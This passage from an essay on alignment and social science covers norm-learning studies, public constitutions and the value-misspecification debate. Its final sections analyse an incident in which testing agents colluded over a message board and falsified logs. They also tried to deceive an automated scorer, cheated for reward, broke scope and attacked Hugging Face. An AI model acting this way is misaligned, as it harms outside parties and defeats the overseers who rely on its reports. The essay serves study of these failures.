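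Li and colleagues report only the best human performance on each norm. Fifty people tried two norms each from a set of 25, so about four people tried each norm. If every participant had a 50 per cent chance of success, at least one of the four would succeed for about 94 per cent of norms (1 − 0.5⁴). The human figure therefore shows that the tasks are solvable, as the researchers intended, but not that people usually do better than Claude.

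The models learned most from their own violations, less from other agents' violations and almost nothing from behaviour that nobody sanctioned. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred a rule that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It did not drop the rule even though other agents broke it 173 times without a red cross. The experiment's design may have contributed, because the prompt kept a lasting record of violations but otherwise showed only the last ten steps, so evidence of permitted behaviour soon disappeared. That doesn't obviously explain why the models learned less from other agents' violations than from their own.

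People in a group also have habits that nobody enforces, and a competent newcomer has to tell these from norms. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a small model that answered difficult exam questions. The small model could see two other models' reasoning only if its messages followed their norm, such as including a particular symbol. Otherwise it received the reply "No response." Another model, often a larger one, edited the small model's messages to fit the norm. When the group also had meaningless habits, the editing models copied those too, and the ones that followed the norm best tended to copy the most.

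Copying everything makes sense when it has no downside, especially if a refusal doesn't reveal what was missing. Wynn and colleagues therefore limited replies to 200 words and introduced habits that use up many words, such as opening with a sonnet. Children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside, but the models apparently didn't. Accuracy and norm-following fell steeply in nearly every version, and both fell by more than half for the strongest editing model. The word limit may explain part of the fall, since one of the study's example norms is to write more than 400 words.

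Li and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they gave all the other agents an unsanctioned habit. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight norms it had already mastered. It still succeeded every time on six, and never mistook the habit for the norm. But these were its easiest norms. The red cross that appears right after an offending step also makes the cause much easier to find than a refusal does, and disapproval in real life is often more like a refusal.

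Gillian Hadfield is an author of both of these studies, the 2018 paper, and the one by Stanczak and colleagues, which means much of the evidence comes from people who helped develop the theory. Still, current models mostly did poorly in the two studies, which makes it hard to claim that a developer can already rely on a model to pick up local norms.

### Asking the public for rules

A developer could avoid some of this guesswork by asking people which rules they want. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, trained a language model on rules from a sample of the American public. The team came from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, and worked in five steps:

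1. They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data.
2. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how a chatbot should behave. After 30 votes, they could add statements of their own. The researchers supplied 21 to begin with.
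3. The researchers removed duplicate, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275 of the 1,127 submitted. They sorted participants into two opinion groups by their votes, and kept the statements that both groups supported.
4. They merged similar statements and turned them into instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
5. They trained one model on this Public constitution and another on the Standard constitution, a published list that Anthropic was then using for its Claude models. Everything else about the training was the same.

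To choose the statements, the researchers multiplied the probabilities that a member of each opinion group would agree:

score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

Suppose group A has 200 members and group B has 100. If 90 per cent of A and 45 per cent of B support a statement, it has 75 per cent support overall but scores 0.41. A statement with 74 per cent support in each group is slightly less popular overall but scores 0.55. In the trial, a statement needed about 0.72, so neither would have passed.

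*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. This is only partly fair, because a statement with less than 72 per cent support in either group could not pass, however popular it was in the other. But the two groups came from patterns in the votes, so people who share an unusual need but otherwise vote like everyone else would have no such protection. The rule also favours safe statements, because it removes the questions on which people disagree. Those are often the questions on which a developer most needs public guidance.

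About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The Public constitution put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour instead of prohibiting bad behaviour. The Public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, including disability. The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and raters found no significant difference in helpfulness.

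Raters also compared the models for harm. The Standard model scored 22 points higher, but the researchers call the measure harmlessness in the text and harmfulness in a table, so it is unclear which model the raters considered safer. The difference is small either way, since a 22-point lead on the usual scale for such ratings means winning about 53 per cent of comparisons. The researchers trained only one model on each constitution, so small differences may have arisen by chance.

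On the opinion surveys that Santurkar and colleagues used, the Public model's answers resembled those of every American political group less than the Standard model's did, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because the Public model more often declined to give an opinion. The participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, which is different from one that shares their views. A developer who had matched the model to Americans' average values would have missed that request.

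The process still left important decisions to the developer. The researchers chose the population, the opening statements, the threshold and the final wording. They published their data and code so that others could criticise these choices. They also admit that they could not directly measure whether a model follows its constitution, and that they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. In the pharmacist's case, for example, the most honest reply may not be the most respectful one. The moral graph at least ranks values for a given context.

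### Published rules and community norms

Like a published value target, a published constitution has the advantage that outsiders can read and dispute it. The Standard constitution drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, good practice in online safety and principles proposed by other organisations. According to Stanczak and colleagues, developers base their rules largely on existing documents and help from legal and other experts, sometimes on public input, and in some cases on their own instincts.

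A published principle becomes a norm in Leibo and colleagues' sense only if somebody sanctions breaches. Users can complain or leave, but if even the researchers can't measure whether a model follows its constitution, outsiders will often struggle to prove a breach. Participants in a public trial also can't make a company adopt the rules they chose.

A developer who relies on a community's norms instead of a written list has a harder problem, because the norms may be unjust. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge this and, like Talat and colleagues, give slavery as an example. In American workplaces today, women do more of the unrewarding tasks, and they both volunteer for them and are asked to do them more often than men. Norms can also discourage political conversations in which people might discover that almost nobody supports an authoritarian government. A model good at recognising sanctions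 would learn to avoid those conversations too. Jacniacki and Bilski warn that such a model could pick up a group's toxic behaviour or manipulate people more easily.

The institutions that fill gaps can fail in the same way. Suppose a hospital's department heads choose the members of a committee that decides what the hospital's assistant should do when the rules are unclear. The committee might rule that pharmacists should always speak to their manager before reporting an error. An assistant that deferred to the committee would be following a legitimate procedure while helping managers hide mistakes. An outside regulator or patients' representatives could correct this, but the developer would have to decide in advance that they can overrule the committee.

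Even in an honest hospital, the assistant may find more than one norm. Managers may praise people who report errors while colleagues shun them, so a prediction of what "the community" will sanction depends on who belongs to it. A model that could predict both reactions could warn the pharmacist about the likely consequences of reporting an error, without treating her colleagues' disapproval as a reason to stay silent. But to decide which reaction should count, the developer would need a view about patients' safety that doesn't come from the ward.

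## Would a better account of values prevent the most serious alignment failures?

Some alignment researchers doubt that a better account of human values would prevent the most serious failures, because they expect those failures to involve AI systems that recognise an action is wrong and take it anyway. For example, a hospital's AI assistant might recognise that it is wrong to help a pharmacist hide a dosing error and still do so, even if the hospital had chosen its rules fairly, published them and let an outside regulator correct them.

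### Choosing, understanding and acting

They doubt this because they separate three problems. Choosing means deciding which values should count and how much, as when the hospital puts patients' safety above loyalty between colleagues. Understanding means the model can work out what those values require, for example that rewording a log to hide an error would endanger patients. Acting means the model tends to do what they require, even when something else would earn a higher score or nobody is checking.

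Most of the social science that alignment researchers have borrowed concerns choosing values for a model or getting the model to understand them. Surveys, values cards and public votes can inform the choice, although someone still has to make it. Value labels, thick descriptions and simulated communities help researchers teach or test understanding. Social science contributes less directly to how a model acts. Experiments on debate may make human feedback more accurate, and researchers can measure the value-action gap, but neither makes a model act on what it has learned.

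### Can developers leave the choice until later?

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a plan in which developers first align a model that can do alignment research, then have it work out how to align much more capable systems. Under this plan, the paper assumes that the hard philosophical questions about values can wait, provided that the first model avoids "egregiously catastrophic outcomes".

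The assumption is plausible because people who disagree about abortion or religion still agree that an AI system should not kill people or sabotage the research it was assigned. Where nearly everyone agrees, a developer doesn't need a formula for combining their views. But this argument applies only to failures that almost everyone would consider terrible. A chatbot that steadily favoured one community's norms over another's could do a lot of harm without counting as a catastrophe.

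Burns and colleagues say they don't consider their assumptions necessarily valid by default. One assumption is that a very capable model will have some concept, such as honesty, that extends to new cases in a way people would endorse if they understood everything the model did. Someone checking this would need an idea of what honesty requires in those cases, so the plan reduces the philosophical work but doesn't remove all of it.

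Their experiments also give social scientists a reason to stay involved. To study how people might supervise a model more capable than themselves, Burns and colleagues had a small model stand in for the people. The small model labelled some data, and a larger model trained on those labels. They then measured how far the larger model got towards the score it would have reached with correct labels:

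share of gap recovered = (score with weak labels − supervisor's score) / (score with correct labels − supervisor's score)

If a supervisor scores 60, and a larger model scores 75 when trained on the supervisor's labels but would score 90 with correct ones, the larger model has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2. Encouraging it to be confident in its own answers raised the figure to nearly 80 per cent. Results were much poorer on the task closest to learning what people prefer, which used data from ChatGPT's reward model.

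The kind of mistake mattered as well as the number. A larger model could learn to ignore random errors. But when the researchers added the supervisor's answer to every prompt, which made its errors easy to copy, the share recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. Human errors may be just as easy for a very capable model to predict. Developers who postpone the philosophy would therefore still need to know how human judgement fails, which is what Irving and Askell wanted social scientists to study.

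### Did GPT-4 weaken the older argument?

Before chatbots were widespread, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, often illustrated the danger with examples of badly specified goals. In an essay by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, someone wishes for his mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, without specifying that he wants her alive and unhurt. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, used the example of the broom in *Fantasia*, which floods a room because Mickey Mouse has told it only to fill a cauldron.

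Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) started a long dispute about whether language models had weakened this case for worry. Barnett observed that GPT-4 usually does what people intend rather than what they literally ask, and gives reasonable answers to ethical questions. His claim was about what MIRI called value identification, the problem of writing down a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person would. This problem lies between getting an AI to understand human values and getting it to care about them. Barnett did not claim that MIRI had expected AI systems to lack that understanding, or that GPT-4 cared about human values.

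A model might understand values without solving this problem, because it could misrepresent or withhold its judgements. Barnett argued that anyone can get GPT-4's judgements by asking, so developers could soon use a similar model as an adequate "human value function". He quoted MIRI's talks and papers to show that its researchers had considered it hard both to specify such a function and to make a system pursue it. He concluded that they should now consider alignment somewhat easier than they once did.

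Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligent system to have trouble predicting what people approve of. In his view, the complexity of human wishes matters because developers have to get all of it into what a system wants, and a system can predict those wishes perfectly without sharing them. He had already written that by alignment he meant getting a powerful system not to destroy everyone, rather than matching exact human values or settling moral dilemmas, and he thought current methods would fail even at that. Yudkowsky therefore largely agrees with Burns and colleagues that the choice of values is not the most urgent problem, although he is far more pessimistic about getting a system to act on human values.

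One commenter, in a summary that Barnett accepted, said that a full description of human values would be very long, but an instruction to ask GPT what is good is short, so developers have less to get right. Another replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also short, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Barnett's defenders answered that a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model could be part of the system that makes the decision. This is a fair point about convenience, but it doesn't show that the system would follow the advice, or that the advice would stay sound if the system searched for plans that the model wrongly approves, which is already a weakness of reward models.

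Barnett seems right about the history, since the passages he quotes describe both specifying goals and pursuing them as serious difficulties. One passage says plainly that working out the intended goals is not enough, which supports Yudkowsky's account of where MIRI saw the greater difficulty. Whether a model's good judgement affects its conduct matters more than this history to anyone deciding what to work on now. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett finds it more plausible that GPT-4's good behaviour generalises, as it might in a person, than that the model only predicts morality without caring about it. He adds that this doesn't immediately imply that systems smarter than people will be easy to align.

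Critics of MIRI also asked how anyone could tell a model that cares from one that only predicts. Vojta Kovarik, a commenter who shares much of MIRI's view, suggested a more practical standard. He accepted that current models care about people's preferences in some sense, but asked whether they still would in new situations and under much stronger pressure to achieve a goal. He would become more optimistic if developers could make models that resist manipulation without extra filters. Researchers can test this standard, unlike a claim about what a model really wants.

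The dispute mostly treats human values as a single function. That is harmless in the burning building case, where nobody wants the mother thrown out of a window. It would work poorly for the pharmacist's dilemma, because people disagree about it and a single function would have to favor one side. The survey evidence gives little reason to think a model's answer would represent the range of people's views.

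### Agents that attacked another company

In July 2026, OpenAI's models came under the kind of pressure Kovarik had in mind while running as agents, which use software tools over many steps, sometimes for days. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of these agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a particular weakness in a program to obtain a secret string called a flag. During the test, agents broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

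The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that some agents, usually ones given impossible tasks, discovered a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

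The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. But they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating, so they looked for ways to deceive it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In fact, OpenAI's scorer didn't check the records, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. In its technical report, OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents' attempts to find the solutions.

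### Knowledge, instructions or reasons?

The agents seem to have known the norm. Their instructions were to use only the specified weakness, and Wijk and colleagues write that agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical but joined anyway. The agents' efforts to disguise their methods also suggest that they knew the rule, although they were hiding from the scorer rather than from people. Wijk and colleagues quote one agent that called the activity malicious and refused to take part, but over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main period of the attack joined in.

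An incomplete instruction explains more, because a task description, like an incomplete contract, can leave out what to do when the task turns out to be impossible. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If OpenAI had removed the impossible tasks, or rewarded agents for reporting that they were stuck, many might never have looked for another route. But the route they took broke a rule they had been given, and most people would know without a rule that failing a test doesn't justify attacking another company.

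After the incident, OpenAI tested how often agents would compromise infrastructure when they had the system prompt and surrounding software that its customers use. The prompt encourages models to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments, this setup could reduce the tendency to less than 1 per cent of its earlier level. This suggests that fuller instructions can make a large difference, but OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together, so the result doesn't show how much either contributed. The agents could already tell that the attack was out of scope, so the prompt may have helped more by giving the rule weight than by informing them.

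The best explanation of the reports is that the agents knew the norm but had too little reason to follow it. In one training exercise, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that such cheating became more common during the training runs behind the incident. Similarly, a pharmacist whose managers praised her for every fast result might stop following safety rules she knew well.

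The agents also had a reason to join in, since Wijk and colleagues found them inclined to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. They developed conventions for assigning work and vetoing one another's actions, and "recruiters" pressed agents with little time left to volunteer for risky experiments. The agents were quite good at fitting in with a community, but it was the wrong one, which is a problem for any proposal to align models by having them learn norms from those around them.

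A psychologist might describe this as group loyalty overriding concern for outsiders, which could help a developer decide what to penalise. But a more accurate account of human values would have given the agents little information they needed. OpenAI's training more obviously lacked a way to detect cheating and withhold the reward.

Social science could have helped with one part of that. OpenAI points out that developers sometimes want a model to find a shortcut, which makes it hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from cheating during training. A pharmacist deserves praise for finding a quicker way to check doses, for example, but not for copying yesterday's signature. Which shortcuts count as cheating depends on norms, and people who do a job usually know those norms better than the designer of an automated test.

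### What the reports leave open

These conclusions depend on the agents' written reasoning and on how it was analysed. The records were so long that Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. At least 7 per cent of the records contained false entries planted by the agents, although all the ones they found were small and obvious tests. When an agent writes that an attack is unethical, this shows that it can apply the word, but not that the judgement affected its decision.

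The causes are harder to establish than the events. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their review did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The researchers also couldn't question the internal research model that made up about 95 per cent of the agents involved. The evidence about training therefore comes from OpenAI, which showed that cheating rose as training went on, but not that rewarding cheating caused the attack. To test that, someone would have to train a similar model without those rewards and give it the same impossible tasks.

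The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR wants such investigations to answer, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned changes would fix the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### Organisations as a cause

Social scientists also argue that it is a mistake to look for the cause only inside the model. Smart and colleagues, citing work by Raji and Dobbe, argue that AI accidents come from ordinary decisions about design and deployment, not from unforeseeable emergent behaviour. They add that companies' profit motive can turn alignment work into product development, and that talk of "misaligned" AI helps developers avoid being held responsible.

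The incident supports the part about ordinary decisions. OpenAI's own timeline includes several warnings, although the company calls the incident the result of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the service they were using to pass messages. It paused the tests, made some repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the significance of the messages. OpenAI didn't detect the later activity until 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

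Better containment or a quicker response could have prevented the attack without changing the agents' values. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded sooner to some early signals, and it has since specified who must act on such warnings and who can stop a test. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

There is less evidence about incentives. Commercial pressure may have influenced the decision to resume the tests so quickly, but the outside investigation did not cover OpenAI's decisions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing. One company's mistakes are therefore less likely to be the whole explanation, but these reports don't distinguish the effects of shared commercial pressures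 from those of shared training methods.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which defines the failure by what the developer intended. But Hugging Face would have suffered the same harm if the attack had been the assigned task. An account that refers only to the developer's intentions therefore leaves out the people outside the company who had no say in the test.

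The model's behaviour matters even when organisational failures also played a part. A hospital that leaves its medicine cupboard unlocked has made a mistake, but it would also want to know why nine in ten of its staff took medicine from it. Containment can fail again, and a more capable model may be harder to contain. Explaining the organisational failures and explaining the model's behaviour require different work, and social scientists can contribute more than a list of values to the organisational side. Researchers who study hospitals, for instance, have long asked why a warning reaches one member of staff but not the person who could act on it.
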